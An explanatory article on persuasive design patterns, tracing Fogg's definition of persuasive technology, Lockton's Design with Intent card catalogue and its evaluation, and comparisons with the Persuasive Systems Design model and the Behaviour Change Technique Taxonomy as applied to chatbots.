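# Persuasive design patterns: from Lockton's catalogue to chatbots

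## Persuasive technology, design patterns and measures of behaviour

Persuasive technologies are interactive systems designed to change what people think or do, without coercion. Examples include a watch that buzzes after an hour of sitting and a chatbot (a program that converses in text or speech) that a health service sets up to help smokers quit. Designers of these systems often reuse the same techniques, such as pre-ticked boxes, reminders, progress bars and friendly characters. They have recorded many of these as design patterns, which are named, reusable descriptions of a recurring problem and a way of solving it, with an example. One catalogue, *Design with Intent* (2010) by Lockton, Harrison and Stanton, contains 101 patterns for influencing behaviour.

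### Fogg's definition

Computer systems that try to change habits existed before the term "persuasive technology". BJ Fogg, a researcher at Stanford University, traces them in *Persuasive Technology* (2003) to programs such as the Body Awareness Resource Network, which taught teenagers about smoking, drugs and exercise from the late 1970s. After a meeting at a 1997 conference on human-computer interaction, Fogg defined a persuasive computer in *Persuasive Computers* (1998) as an interactive technology that attempts to change attitudes or behaviours.

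The word "attempts" matters because Fogg makes intent a condition of persuasion. A rainstorm may lead people to buy umbrellas, but it doesn't persuade them, because nobody intended that effect. In Fogg's account machines have no intentions of their own, so the intent must come from the people who make, distribute or use them. A games company may design a game to teach children healthy habits, a mother may give her son an electronic organiser to make him tidier, or a dieter may buy a calorie counter to change their own eating. With chatbots, these people often want different things. A software company may build a general-purpose chatbot without specifically aiming to persuade anyone. An operator (the company or organisation that deploys a chatbot and decides what it is for) may use it to sell insurance, while the customer may only want to know what a policy covers.

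The 2003 book *Persuasive Technology* also limits persuasion to voluntary change brought about without coercion or deception. Fogg's students repeatedly brought in banner ads with false alarms, such as a warning that the computer was running out of resources, as examples of persuasion on the web. Fogg classed these ads as deception, regardless of how many clicks they got.

### Tool, medium and social actor

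Fogg (1998) also proposed that computers play three roles, and illustrated each with ways to get an organisation to recycle its paper. As a tool, a computer makes something easier or supplies useful information. It could weigh the paper in the bin and calculate how many trees the staff had saved. As a medium, it gives people an experience. A screen on the bin could make cause and effect visible by showing a tree that grows as paper goes in. As a social actor, it prompts social responses. It could thank people aloud for each sheet, or take the form of a tree that smiles and tells jokes. Fogg did not test these design ideas.

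Most products mix the roles, as *Persuasive Technology* notes. A chatbot is most obviously a social actor, because it greets, takes turns and apologises, but it works as a tool when it fills in a form for the user, and it is closer to a medium when it plays the interviewer so that a nervous applicant can practise. Fogg later attached sixteen principles of persuasion to the roles. In *Can Digital Personal Assistants persuade people to exercise?*, Paay, Kjeldskov and colleagues (2022) used one principle from each role in a voice assistant that led people through exercises: suggestions for the tool, virtual rewards for the medium and praise for the social actor.

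### Where design patterns come from

The pattern form began in architecture, with *A Pattern Language* (1977) by Christopher Alexander and his colleagues. The book contains 253 patterns under the headings of towns, buildings and construction. Examples in the Harvard Graduate School of Design's user's guide to the book (2019) include arranging the light in a house so that people walk towards it on their way to stairs and entrances, and giving a couple with children a part of the home to themselves.

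Tidwell's *Common Ground* (1999), an early collection of patterns for computer interfaces, uses Alexander's "Entrance Transition" to illustrate the pattern form. The problem is how to make a house feel shut off from the street. The solution is a space between the street and the front door where the path changes in light, sound, direction, surface or level and, most of all, in view. An architect can build this in many ways. Tidwell points out that the pattern gives the builder something to make, whereas a rule might only forbid something, and that it also carries a value, in this case privacy. The same is true of patterns that influence behaviour, although the value may be the operator's rather than the user's.

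Programmers took up the idea in the 1980s. Alexander wanted people to design their own homes, and Beck and Cunningham (1987) argued in *Using Pattern Languages for Object-Oriented Programs* that computer users should likewise design their own programs. They wrote five patterns for designing windows on a screen and put them in order, because each decision limits the next. The designer first decides which windows to have and what each is for, then divides them into panes, then fills the menus. After a day of practice, one team of specialists without detailed knowledge of the underlying software produced interfaces that Beck and Cunningham considered very reasonable, but there was no comparison team working without the patterns.

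Each of Tidwell's patterns states a context, a problem, the "forces" that pull the designer in different directions, and a rule for settling them, with good and bad examples. Later interface collections use a plainer layout. Lockton, Harrison and Stanton, in *Exploring Design Patterns for Sustainable Behaviour* (2014), describe the typical entry as a short title, a picture of a very clear example, and a text under the headings What, When, Why and How. The "Progress Indicator", as DePaul University's *Tidwell's Patterns* sets it out, fits in a few lines:

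- What: show how much time remains in a slow operation.
- Use when: the operation takes more than two seconds.
- Why: users learn how long they must wait, and that the system is still working.
- How: draw a bar that shows the proportion of time left, perhaps with a figure, and let the user cancel.

The same problem arises in conversation, where a chatbot has no progress bar to show. It can instead write that a search will take about a minute and offer to stop.

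A catalogue entry records what designers have found useful, which is weaker than evidence that it works. Tidwell warns in *Designing Interfaces* that "a catalog of patterns is not a checklist", since counting the patterns in a product does not measure its quality and a good pattern can be a poor answer in the wrong setting. Patterns for changing behaviour deserve more caution, because designers broadly agree on how to show a delay but not on how to get people to boil less water in a kettle. For problems of that kind, Lockton and colleagues say a pattern can only suggest a possible solution.

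### The microwave door

Lockton, a design researcher then at Brunel University in London, found persuasion too narrow a frame for design that influences behaviour. A microwave oven, for example, will not run with its door open, so people shut the door without the manufacturer having to convince them of anything. *The Design with Intent Method* (Lockton, Harrison and Stanton, 2010) interprets persuasive technology as requiring a change of attitude before a change of behaviour, which excludes such cases even though safety engineers routinely work with them.

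This reading is not quite fair to Fogg. Fogg's definition covers attitudes *or* behaviours, and the 1998 paper recommends behaviour as the test of a persuasive computer because it is harder to change than attitude, matters more to people who want results in the world, and can be measured without relying on users' self-reports. The microwave still falls outside the definition, but the reason is that its door leaves the user no choice. In a 2008 talk, *Design with Intent*, Lockton placed such devices towards the coercive side of persuasion, and added that people seldom mind them because they usually help with something people want, such as staying safe. A catalogue of ways to influence behaviour will therefore include patterns that are not persuasion in Fogg's sense, such as a banking chatbot refusing to send money until the customer has confirmed the payee's name.

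The definition also doesn't clearly separate persuasive design from design in general. The design theorist Johan Redström has suggested that all design may be persuasive, since every object is made with some use in mind. A chair, for example, encourages people to sit. Lockton and colleagues accept the point but focus on systems intended to produce behaviour different from what is usual in the situation, or to guide users who would otherwise have little idea what to do.

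### Five things a study can measure

Behaviour can change without a change in attitude, and the reverse can also happen. *Attitudes, meaning, emotion and motivation in design for behaviour change* (Lockton, 2012) cites research in which people who think the world should burn less fossil fuel do not necessarily drive less. Attitudes predict behaviour better when they are as specific as the act. For example, someone's attitude to turning down the thermostat in early spring is a better guide to whether they do it than their general concern for the environment. Sometimes the attitude follows the behaviour, as when a council changes its waste collection, residents start to recycle, and some of them then conclude that they are green.

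Studies of persuasive systems measure at least five things. Engagement is how much users use the system. Attitude is how favourably they regard an action, and intention is what they plan to do. Behaviour is what they actually do, especially the target behaviour, which is the specific action a designer wants them to take or avoid. The final outcome is what the behaviour is meant to achieve, such as better health.

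In an invented example of how these can differ, an asthma clinic gives its patients a chatbot to encourage them to take a preventive inhaler twice a day, or 14 times a week. An electronic counter on the inhaler records each dose.

| Measure | What the clinic records | First month | Fourth month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Conversations per patient per week | 2 | 5 |
| Attitude | Agreement that the inhaler is worth taking (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.2 |
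| Intention | Doses patients plan to take next week | 10 | 13 |
| Behaviour | Doses on the counter per week | 8 | 8 |
| Final outcome | Asthma attacks per 100 patients per month | 6 | 6 |

The patients talk to the chatbot in the evening. They like its character, learn what the drug does and resolve to take it. In the morning they are late for work and miss the dose because the inhaler is in the bathroom cabinet. A clip that fastens the inhaler to the toothbrush might lead to more doses on the dose counter than the chatbot does, without increasing the time patients spend chatting. Even then, the attacks might continue if patients breathe in at the wrong moment and little of the drug reaches their lungs.

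Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, a model from psychology, links some of these steps. It treats an intention as a weighted sum of a person's attitude, the approval they expect from others and the control they believe they have, and holds that people act on the intention when they have the opportunity. Lockton objects that the model emphasises plans and offers little on situations and habits, which are the source of the asthma patients' difficulties. Intention is therefore useful evidence of a chatbot's effect on plans, but it cannot replace the dose counter as a measure of behaviour.

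### Trials and effect sizes

Suppose the counter had instead gone up from 8 doses to 9, perhaps because the pollen season had started and patients felt worse. A randomised trial accounts for this by choosing at random which patients get the chatbot. The others form the control group. The season affects both groups alike, so a difference between them beyond what chance would produce is evidence that the chatbot had an effect.

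What a trial can show depends on what the control group receives. Comparing the chatbot with no chatbot tests its character, reminders, information and novelty together. To learn whether the reminders matter, the clinic has to give the control group the same chatbot with the reminders switched off. Fogg recommended this second kind of comparison in 1998, because comparing one program with one leaflet shows only which of those two is better. Paay and colleagues had each of their 48 participants exercise under all four conditions (suggestions, virtual rewards, praise and no feedback), so that people served as their own controls. They recorded repetitions, time and heart rate. These measure behaviour in a laboratory session, but they don't show whether anyone exercised more at home the following week.

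Trials count different things, such as doses, steps or cigarettes, so researchers convert their results to a common scale. An effect size is the difference between two groups in standard-deviation units, written *d* or *g* (*g* includes a small correction that matters mostly in small studies). The standard deviation describes how widely individuals spread around their average. If the chatbot group takes 9 doses a week, the control group 8, and the standard deviation is 4, then

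*d* = (9 − 8) / 4 = 0.25.

If the number of doses taken follows a bell curve, the average patient in the chatbot group takes more doses than about 60% of the control group. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but these labels don't take practical importance into account. One extra dose a week may matter a lot or not at all, depending on the drug.

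A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones, which are usually larger. For example, if *d* is 0.10 in a trial of 400 people and 0.50 in a trial of 100, the plain average is 0.30, but the average weighted by the number of people is 0.18. If researchers leave disappointing trials unpublished, the average is too high. If half of the trials measured intention and half measured behaviour, the average doesn't describe the effect on either.

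### Two kinds of chatbot

Chatbots, also called conversational agents, differ in how they produce their replies. A rule-based chatbot chooses them from scripts written in advance. Designers can keep control of a conversation by limiting what the user can say. The voice assistant that Paay and colleagues built accepted only "yes" and "no", to avoid speech recognition errors. In a rule-based system, the designer can identify the line of the script that applies a persuasive pattern. Praise, for example, is a scripted sentence that every user receives on reaching that point.

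A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and writes a new reply each time. The operator of an LLM chatbot writes instructions, such as to praise effort and suggest a walk after lunch, and the model words its reply using those instructions and the user's latest message. It can answer objections that no scriptwriter foresaw, but it can also skip the praise, overdo it or give a false reason, and the operator will find out only by reading transcripts.

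Trials of rule-based and LLM chatbots give designers different information. A trial of a rule-based chatbot tests a script that another team could run again word for word. In an LLM trial, two patients in the same group may have had quite different conversations, and the operator may have moved to a newer model by the time the results appear.

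## Lockton's catalogue and how designers use it

### From a blog to a pack of cards

Design with Intent began as a collection of ways to restrict people. From 2005 Lockton gathered examples through a blog, *Architectures of Control in Design*, and kept them in a spreadsheet. In a doctoral thesis (2013), Lockton explains how they became a design tool. In 1973 the University of Texas at Austin paved an area with pebbles to make it uncomfortable for barefoot protesters. A transport company could, hypothetically, disable a suspected criminal's travel card remotely. In both cases the designer restricts access according to some characteristic of the user. Describing the aim in this general way allowed Lockton to look for other uses of it, such as the round slots in a bottle bank that keep out other rubbish.

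This reasoning came from TRIZ, a problem-solving method that engineers derived from the study of patents. The engineer restates a specific problem as a general one, looks up general solutions and adapts one to the specific problem. Version 0.1 of Design with Intent linked ten general behaviours to techniques for producing them, and Lockton tried it on the problem of stopping people from sleeping on park benches. It generated solutions, but the thesis describes almost all of them as "anti-user and generally unfriendly". Later versions were mainly for environmental and social projects, such as saving energy at home.

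The first widely distributed version of the catalogue was 0.9, a poster with supporting sheets. In it, Lockton, Harrison and Stanton sorted 47 patterns into six lenses (*Design for Behaviour Change*, 2009). A lens is Lockton's word for a group of patterns that share one discipline's view of behaviour. Workshop participants then suggested new patterns and clearer groupings, and version 1.0 came out in April 2010 as a pack of 101 cards in eight lenses. The Persuasive lens became Interaction, the Visual lens became Perceptual, and the Ludic and Machiavellian lenses were new.

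### The eight lenses

The table gives one card from each lens of the 2010 pack.

| Lens | Patterns | Source of the ideas | One card | Example on the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural | 12 | Buildings, town planning, traffic management | Angles: slope things so that some actions are easier | Cigarette bins with sloping tops, to discourage people from leaving litter there |
| Errorproofing | 10 | Safety engineering, medical devices, manufacturing | Matched affordances: make parts fit only the right way round | The cut corner of a SIM card |
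| Interaction | 10 | Computer interfaces, persuasive technology | Simulation & feedforward: preview the results of a choice | An online savings calculator |
| Ludic | 11 | Games and play | Challenges & targets: give people something to aim at | A donation tub laid out as a target for thrown coins |
| Perceptual | 17 | Psychology of how people see patterns and meanings | Perceived affordances: choose a form that suggests an action | Recycling bins with holes shaped like the waste |
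| Cognitive | 15 | Behavioural economics, cognitive psychology | Commitment & consistency: get people to commit to a goal | A "We are saving oil" sticker for householders |
| Machiavellian | 14 | Pricing, advertising, planned obsolescence | Anchoring: control what people compare a choice with | An expensive dish that raises what diners expect to pay |
| Security | 12 | Crime prevention, access control | Where you are: vary the options by location | Supermarket trolleys whose wheels lock outside the car park |

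Two of these examples have measurements behind them. According to the Commitment & consistency card, householders in a 1976 study who received the sticker used 10% less heating oil than groups who didn't. *Models of the user* (Lockton, Harrison and Stanton, 2012) summarises research by Duffy and Verges (2009) on the shaped holes. Bins with specialised lids raised recycling of drinks containers by 34% and cut the number of wrong items by 95%, compared with bins without them. Most cards have only a photograph and a sentence or two. Some examples are closer to rumour, such as the lift buttons on the Fake affordances card that "reputedly" do nothing to close the doors.

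The boundaries between lenses are loose. The Perceptual lens includes seductive atmospherics, such as the smell of baking in a sandwich shop, and the Security lens includes coercive atmospherics, such as blue lighting that makes it hard for drug users to find a vein. Both patterns use light, sound or smell to influence people, and differ only in whether the designer wants to encourage or hinder a behaviour. Lockton and colleagues wanted the lenses to get designers out of their professional habits, and did not intend a rigorous classification. A safety engineer, for example, tends to think of interlocks and warnings, while a graphic designer thinks of colour and layout.

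A lens can also suggest uses that its original discipline would not. Lockton and colleagues say the Security lens is often unfriendly, because designers who adopt it treat users as guilty until proven innocent, but they add that people could use the same patterns on their own habits. For example, someone who gambles too much might ask a bank's chatbot to refuse payments to betting sites. The chatbot's designer would have to make that connection without help from the pack, because its only chatbot is a version of ELIZA, on the card for Mimicry & mirroring.

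### Why the cards have questions on them

Patterns in version 0.9 showed an imaginary user's thought under the title. For Defaults it was "What happens if I leave the settings how they are?" Advice and examples followed, with one or two badges showing whether the pattern enabled, motivated or constrained behaviour. The 2010 card for Defaults is much shorter, with a picture, a sentence about the picture, and a question to the designer about whether the default setting could be the behaviour they would prefer.

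All 101 cards follow this form. Most of the questions begin "Can you", and many of the others begin "What happens if". Lockton and colleagues shortened the text after feedback from workshops. They took the idea of using questions from the social marketing specialist Nedra Weinreich, who had adapted version 0.9 for a textbook. The idea ultimately comes from *How to Solve It* (1945), in which the mathematician George Pólya teaches problem-solving through questions. Questions suit a field without agreed solutions because a designer can answer no and move on to the next card.

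The question format, however, leaves out how well a pattern works and when it fails. The 2009 text for Interlock, which blocks one action until the user completes another, included a warning that drivers had hated cars that wouldn't start until they fastened their seatbelts. The 2010 card omits this warning, so a designer who has only the card must find out from other sources or from annoyed users how much obstruction people will accept.

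### Inspiration mode and prescription mode

Lockton and colleagues devised two ways of using version 0.9. In inspiration mode, designers start from the patterns, without having to decide first what kind of problem they have. They read the brief, take one lens at a time, ask how each pattern might apply and write down every idea. If they get stuck, they can combine two patterns. A group can divide the lenses among its members, who then explain them to one another.

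Prescription mode starts from the brief and is closer to TRIZ:

1. Describe the problem in a sentence.
2. Match it to one of eleven general types of target behaviour.
3. Look up the patterns listed for that type, usually 15 to 25 of them.
4. Use each pattern to think of concepts for the original problem.
5. Compare the concepts with the project's budget, technology and other limits.

Lockton and colleagues derived the eleven types from existing examples and don't regard the list as complete. Seven types (S1 to S7) concern interactions between a user and a system, and four (U1 to U4) concern interactions between users.

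| Type | What the designer wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Users follow steps in a set order | A customer completes every stage of an online order |
| S2 | Users follow a process in the way that best suits the circumstances | Someone showers for only as long as necessary |
| S3 | Users choose among alternatives, with guidance | Diners pick the healthier canteen meal |
| S4 | Only certain users get access | A cash machine requires the right PIN |
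| S5 | Only users who already behave in a certain way get access | Traffic lights turn green for drivers within the speed limit |
| S6 | Nobody uses the thing in a particular way | An armrest stops people lying on a bench |
| S7 | A function works only in the right surroundings | Office lights stay off when there is enough daylight |
| U1 | Users stay apart | Cars follow a one-way system through a car park |
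| U2 | Users mix | Staff from different departments meet in an atrium |
| U3 | Nobody blocks the others | A wide concourse lets people pass a group |
| U4 | Users pass at a controlled rate | A moving walkway takes visitors past a museum exhibit |

The types reflect the catalogue's origins in buildings, traffic and access control. U1 to U4 are of little use for a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. Habits are also hard to classify. For a brief about closing the curtains at night, Lockton and colleagues chose S1 because they reasoned that closing them could become a step in an evening routine. The same reasoning would put using a twice-daily inhaler under S1, although most of the difficulty with an inhaler is remembering to start.

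### A worked example: the card in the cash machine

Older cash machines gave out the money before returning the card, and some customers took the money and left without their card. Psychologists call this a postcompletion error, in which a person reaches their main goal and forgets a remaining step. Leaving the original in a photocopier is another example.

Lockton and colleagues used the problem to demonstrate prescription mode. Their brief was "We don't want users to leave their cards in ATMs after use". Other parts of a cash machine fit other types (the PIN is an S4 measure, and the space between neighbouring machines is U1), but this brief concerns the order in which customers do things, so they chose S1. For S1 the method suggests 22 patterns, with some from each of the six lenses. These are some of the concepts that resulted:

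| Pattern in version 0.9 | Concept for the cash machine |
|---|---|
| Positioning & layout | Place the slots so that the customer's hand must pass through the space occupied by the card to reach the cash |
| Removal | Let customers swipe or tap the card, so that it never stays in the machine |
| Interlock | Hold back the cash until the customer has taken the card |
| Kairos | Show a message at the moment when the customer should take the card |
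| Computers as social actors | Have the machine talk customers through the process, as a bank teller would |
| Prominence & visibility | Make the card slot large or brightly coloured |
| Scarcity | Charge a penalty for replacing a lost card |
| Surveillance | Use a camera to spot the mistake and call the customer back |

Several of these already existed. Some machines had customers insert and remove the card before the transaction began, and the Swedish bank SEB had installed talking machines, mainly for people with impaired vision or reading difficulties. The interlock, which had become standard, returns the card while the customer is still waiting for the money, so the customer doesn't have to remember to take it afterwards.

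As evidence, Lockton and colleagues cite Zimmerman and Bridger (2000), who compared the two sequences. When the card came out first, withdrawals were at least 22% more time-efficient and nobody lost a card. One drawback of the interlock is that a customer who wants a second transaction must reinsert the card and re-enter the PIN, and in 1990 banks still disagreed about which sequence served customers better. Zimmerman and Bridger largely avoided this problem by having the machine ask earlier whether the customer wanted anything else.

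Their result is good evidence for the interlock but little evidence for the method that suggested it. Lockton and colleagues knew the answer before they began, and they acknowledge a risk that they engineered their concepts to fit familiar designs. They call the example a demonstration rather than a test. The method also doesn't rank its suggestions, so a designer without Zimmerman and Bridger's measurements would have found the interlock in the same list as penalty fees and cameras, and would have had to rely on judgement to choose between them. Some concepts could also do harm. For example, a machine that draws too much attention to the card might lead people to forget the cash.

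### The Brunel workshops

To see how other people used the toolkit, Lockton and colleagues ran workshops at Brunel with 16 design students and recent graduates, some working in pairs and some alone. The four briefs covered waste at home or at work: boiling too much water in the kettle, leaving the curtains open at night, printing unneeded pages, and letting the tap run while brushing teeth. Participants had 15 minutes per exercise, plus time for reading and discussion, and were told to produce as many ideas as they could.

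All participants first brainstormed without having seen the toolkit, producing 84 concepts in total. They then used inspiration mode and produced 112, a third more. Two exercises in prescription mode followed. Participants produced 88 concepts for a target behaviour the organisers had chosen and 89 for one they chose themselves. The order of the briefs varied, which matters because some were easier than others. The printing brief led to 113 concepts and the kettle brief to 83.

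Some of the ideas were practical, such as a kettle with a filling chamber as wide as a cup, so that the water reaches the same level in both. Others were less practical, such as a tap that squirts water in the user's face if it runs for too long, and a window with a scary face that glows in the dark until somebody closes the curtains. Nobody used a metaphor or a preview of consequences while brainstorming, but once participants had the toolkit, its patterns for these led to several concepts, including a picture of a tree that shrinks to a stump as the user prints. These new kinds of idea may be a better argument for the toolkit than the total of 112, since a designer can usually get more ideas by working longer but may never think of an unfamiliar kind. Still, one would expect roughly this result after giving people a list of kinds to try.

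The totals are weak evidence. Brainstorming always came first, so participants had warmed up by the time they saw the patterns, and they may have been tired by the later exercises. No control group spent the second session brainstorming again. The most prolific pair produced nearly three times as many concepts as the least prolific, so in a group of 16 a few people could shift the totals. Inspiration mode also didn't help everyone. Lockton and colleagues counted the concepts but didn't score their quality, because they had asked for quantity. They used version 0.9, so the workshops did not test the 101 cards. Nobody built the concepts and tried them on users, so the results don't show whether any of them would have saved water, paper or energy.

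Most participants didn't have time to consider all the relevant patterns in the toolkit. Some worked through a lens in order, while others picked whatever caught their eye, perhaps because of an interesting picture. In prescription mode, pairs often forgot the target behaviour once they started talking, and Lockton and colleagues concluded that participants hadn't understood the eleven types well. Few applied the Architectural patterns to anything without a physical form. For example, they tended to think of Segmentation & spacing in terms of paper trays and water tanks, though it might also have suggested splitting a document into parts that people could print separately. A chatbot team would face the same difficulty with most of the Architectural lens. In a conversation, Segmentation & spacing might mean asking for one piece of information per message instead of presenting a long form.

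The participants also had different ideas about why people behave as they do. Several master's students, mainly from south-east Asia, had never seen limescale in a kettle before they came to Britain. They thought people overfilled their kettles on purpose, so that the water in the cup came from the top, away from the scale on the heating element. If they were right, a kettle that boils exactly one cup would annoy its owner, and a filter would be a better solution. Designers can't settle that question with a pattern, and the participants had no time during the workshops to ask kettle owners.

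### Pinballs, shortcuts and thoughtful users

Lockton (2009), in *Modelling users*, distinguished three ways designers think about the people they want to influence. With a "pinball" model, they treat users as simple components to push around. This can be hostile, as with a deliberately uncomfortable bench, but *Modelling users* also gives the example of medical equipment with differently shaped connectors, which protect patients from a wrong connection even if staff don't understand why the shapes differ. With a "shortcut" model, designers expect users to do whatever takes the least effort. With a "thoughtful" model, they expect users to think about what they are doing and respond to reasons.

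A year later Lockton collected designers' assumptions at UX London, a conference for people who design websites, software and services. In two workshops, about 130 participants wrote statements on sticky notes about what users are like and grouped similar ones. Lockton and colleagues set aside 124 of the 492 statements as too specific or impossible to group, and sorted the remaining 368 into 25 clusters. Many of the clusters contradicted one another, and they had names such as "users are stupid", "users want the easiest way to do things" and "users want to discover and explore".

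They then used ideas from systems theory to arrange the clusters along a spectrum. A pinball user is a linear system, which always gives the same response to the same input. A shortcut user is a self-regulating system, like the governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Such a system works towards a fixed goal with no more effort than necessary, which in people means stopping at the first option that seems good enough. A thoughtful user is a learning system, which can change its own goal.

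The same design can suit all three. Suppose a manufacturer sets a washing machine to 30°C by default. Some people press start without realising they can change the temperature. Others know they can, but assume the setting is probably right or that changing it isn't worth the trouble. A third group explores the alternatives and treats 30°C as a starting point. A 30°C wash doesn't show which kind of user pressed the button, and the same person may be thoughtful about a wool jumper and take a shortcut with the towels. Lockton and colleagues make a similar point about the designers' statements, all of which they could imagine applying to themselves at some time.

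Lockton and colleagues match the pinball model with Interlock and with Choice editing, which removes unwanted options, as when governments took leaded petrol off the market. They match the shortcut model with Simplicity, Portions and Social proof (showing people what others do), and the thoughtful model with Real-time feedback and Provoke empathy. They inferred these links and had not tested them. The workshop doesn't independently confirm the three models either, because Lockton had published them a year before the designers wrote their notes. The notes also don't show how many designers think users are stupid, because participants could write down assumptions they had heard from clients and disagreed with.

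The models are more useful for spotting where a design might go wrong. From 2002, building regulations in England and Wales required new homes to have some light fittings that took only low-energy bulbs. One manufacturer responded with a pinball design, a three-pin fitting that ordinary bulbs didn't fit. Lockton and colleagues warn that such designs risk reactance, the resistance people show when they feel their freedom to choose is threatened, and that it could turn users against other environmental products too. Householders could also get round the restriction, and Lockton's blog had explained how to put a normal bulb in the fitting and save £10.

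Designs for shortcut and thoughtful users have their own weaknesses. In EcoIsland, a game for households, a family's island sinks if its members don't cut their carbon emissions together. The sinking island is meant to turn a complicated subject into one vivid picture. In a trial with six families, environmental awareness rose but behaviour did not change significantly, although a trial that small could easily miss a modest effect. Designers who expect thoughtful users often provide information and assume that people who want to save energy will manage to do so. A review of 45 American studies of household energy use found that income, home size and similar facts predicted energy saving better than people's stated attitudes did.

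An operator's instructions to an LLM chatbot also contain a model of the user, even if nobody has discussed it. An energy supplier that tells its chatbot to recommend one tariff and mention the others only on request is assuming that customers want a shortcut. Lockton and colleagues propose offering several levels in one system: an automatic choice, a clear recommendation and detailed information. A conversation suits this well because customers who want to know more can ask, but the detail has to be accurate and customers have to know that other tariffs exist.

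### Later work and the lack of independent tests

Lockton added the three models to the toolkit as another way to select patterns, and used them with colleagues in workshops for organisations including Jaguar Land Rover, Philips and West Sussex County Council. Since then Lockton has written more about designers' assumptions than about new patterns. Lockton's slides for a 2017 talk quote Adam Greenfield's remark that every piece of technology "encodes a hypothesis about human behavior". In a later book chapter, *Design, behaviour change and the Design with Intent toolkit*, Lockton presents the patterns as a way to explore a problem and its possible solutions together, and calls for more reflection on the assumptions behind them. Lockton also objects on the toolkit's website that designers often consider behaviour "simplistically". The 2017 slides announced a follow-up book for 2018, but in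 2026 the website still described it as work in progress, so the 2010 cards remain the main version.

Designers have taken up Lockton's patterns. The website lists users in industry, government and education, and translations into Czech and Brazilian Portuguese. *Setting-driven design* (2025), which proposes a method of the same name, includes Design with Intent among the approaches to behaviour change with a stronger focus on design. For his thesis, Lockton surveyed early users on whether and how they had used the toolkit, and described cases of designers applying it to their own projects. Lockton and colleagues argue that the most important test of a method for generating ideas is probably whether people find it useful and keep using it.

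That is a reasonable test of a brainstorming aid, but a weaker one of a toolkit for changing behaviour, because designers may enjoy the cards and still produce kettles that people overfill. In a stronger test, many teams would work on the same brief for the same amount of time, with the cards given to a random selection of them. Judges who didn't know which teams had the cards could score the concepts, and real users could try the best from each group. No independent test of this kind seems to have been published. In 2010 Lockton and colleagues planned to prototype some of their concepts and compare how much energy or other resources people used with the prototypes and with existing products. The evidence in the thesis comes instead from workshops, worked examples, case studies and the survey. For further work, it recommends, among other things, a systematic review of how well behaviour change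 techniques perform.

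## Three pattern collections applied to one chatbot

A Design with Intent card can give a designer an idea. The Persuasive Systems Design model is for specifying software exactly enough for a programmer to build it, and the Behaviour Change Technique Taxonomy gives health researchers standard terms for describing the programmes they test in trials. The differences are easiest to see when all three are applied to a single brief, such as a chatbot that an employer provides to help office staff take a ten-minute walk after lunch.

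### The Persuasive Systems Design model

*Persuasive Systems Design* (Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa, 2009) lists 28 principles for software that aims to change attitudes or behaviour. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa took most of them from Fogg, whose framework they had used two years earlier to assess four Finnish websites for people giving up smoking. According to Harjumaa, in *On the development of persuasive systems* (2014), Fogg's principles were a useful source of ideas, but they overlapped, some were more abstract than others, and Fogg hadn't explained clearly enough how to turn them into something a programmer could build.

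The 28 principles fall into four groups of seven:

- Primary task support helps users do what they came to do: reduction, tunnelling, tailoring, personalisation, self-monitoring, simulation and rehearsal.
- Dialogue support concerns how the system responds to users: praise, rewards, reminders, suggestion, similarity, liking and social role.
- Credibility support gives users reasons to believe the system: trustworthiness, expertise, surface credibility, real-world feel, authority, third-party endorsements and verifiability.
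- Social support draws on other people's influence: social learning, social comparison, normative influence, social facilitation, cooperation, competition and recognition.

Each entry has a sentence on why the principle persuades, an example requirement and an example implementation. A requirement states something the software must do, which a programmer can build and a tester can check. For reduction, the requirement is that the system should reduce the effort of performing the target behaviour, and the implementation is a mobile application that lists sensible choices at fast-food restaurants. Some examples fit their principles badly. Under normative influence, the requirement is to bring together people who share a goal, but the implementation is an application that shows pictures of babies harmed by their mothers' smoking.

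Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa expect a team to start from seven postulates, or basic assumptions. One is that persuasion should always be open, with the overall goal clear at every step. Another is that a system shouldn't disturb people at a bad moment, for instance by reminding them to take their blood pressure medicine while they are giving a presentation. The team then analyses who wants the change, what the users and their situation are like, and what kind of message would suit them before choosing principles.

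For the walking chatbot, this analysis would show that the employer chose the goal rather than the employees. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa recommend letting people personalise an assigned goal, because assigned goals work through the goals people then set for themselves. Tikka, Tiitinen and colleagues (2025) develop this part of the model by combining it with self-determination theory, in which autonomy, competence and relatedness are basic psychological needs. An employee who can choose the days, or tell the chatbot to stop, keeps more autonomy than one who receives the same message every day at one o'clock.

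The model also leaves out some methods on purpose. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa reject surveillance because people often can't choose whether someone observes them, and conditioning (training a behaviour through rewards and penalties) partly because it is often not done openly. They exclude reciprocity, the urge to return a favour, because they consider it a characteristic of the user and not a feature of the system. Lockton's pack has cards for Surveillance, Unpredictable reinforcement and Reciprocation, so a designer who moves from the cards to the model won't find a place for every idea.

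*Persuasive Systems Design* is a conceptual paper that illustrates the principles with the Nike+ running system but doesn't test them. Harjumaa later tried the model in design sessions for two products, with nine participants in all, and found that it helped them identify new features. These were case studies without a comparison group, so they don't show how many features the participants would have found unaided. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* that other researchers have criticised the 28 principles as incomplete and overlapping. Social learning and social facilitation, for example, both involve showing users that other people are performing the behaviour.

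### The technique taxonomy and its successor

If one health trial report mentions "motivational support" and another "encouragement", readers can't tell whether the two programmes did the same thing, and nobody can repeat either. Susan Michie, a health psychologist at University College London, and colleagues published the Behaviour Change Technique Taxonomy in 2013 to give such reports a common vocabulary. A behaviour change technique is the smallest active component of a programme meant to change behaviour. Michie and colleagues began with 124 techniques from six earlier lists. Fourteen experts rated the names and definitions, and another 18 sorted the techniques by similarity. The final taxonomy has 93 techniques in 16 groups, and each technique has a code, such as 1.1 for Goal setting (behaviour).

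Researchers have used the taxonomy in more than 5,000 published studies, to describe a new programme or to code old reports and look for techniques that the more successful programmes share. It can also describe typed conversation. *Co-creating a program theory and evaluability assessment* codes Jigsaw Live Chat, an Irish service in which young people exchange messages with mental health staff, and finds ten of the 93 techniques. One is goal setting, which here means choosing a specific activity to work on during the session.

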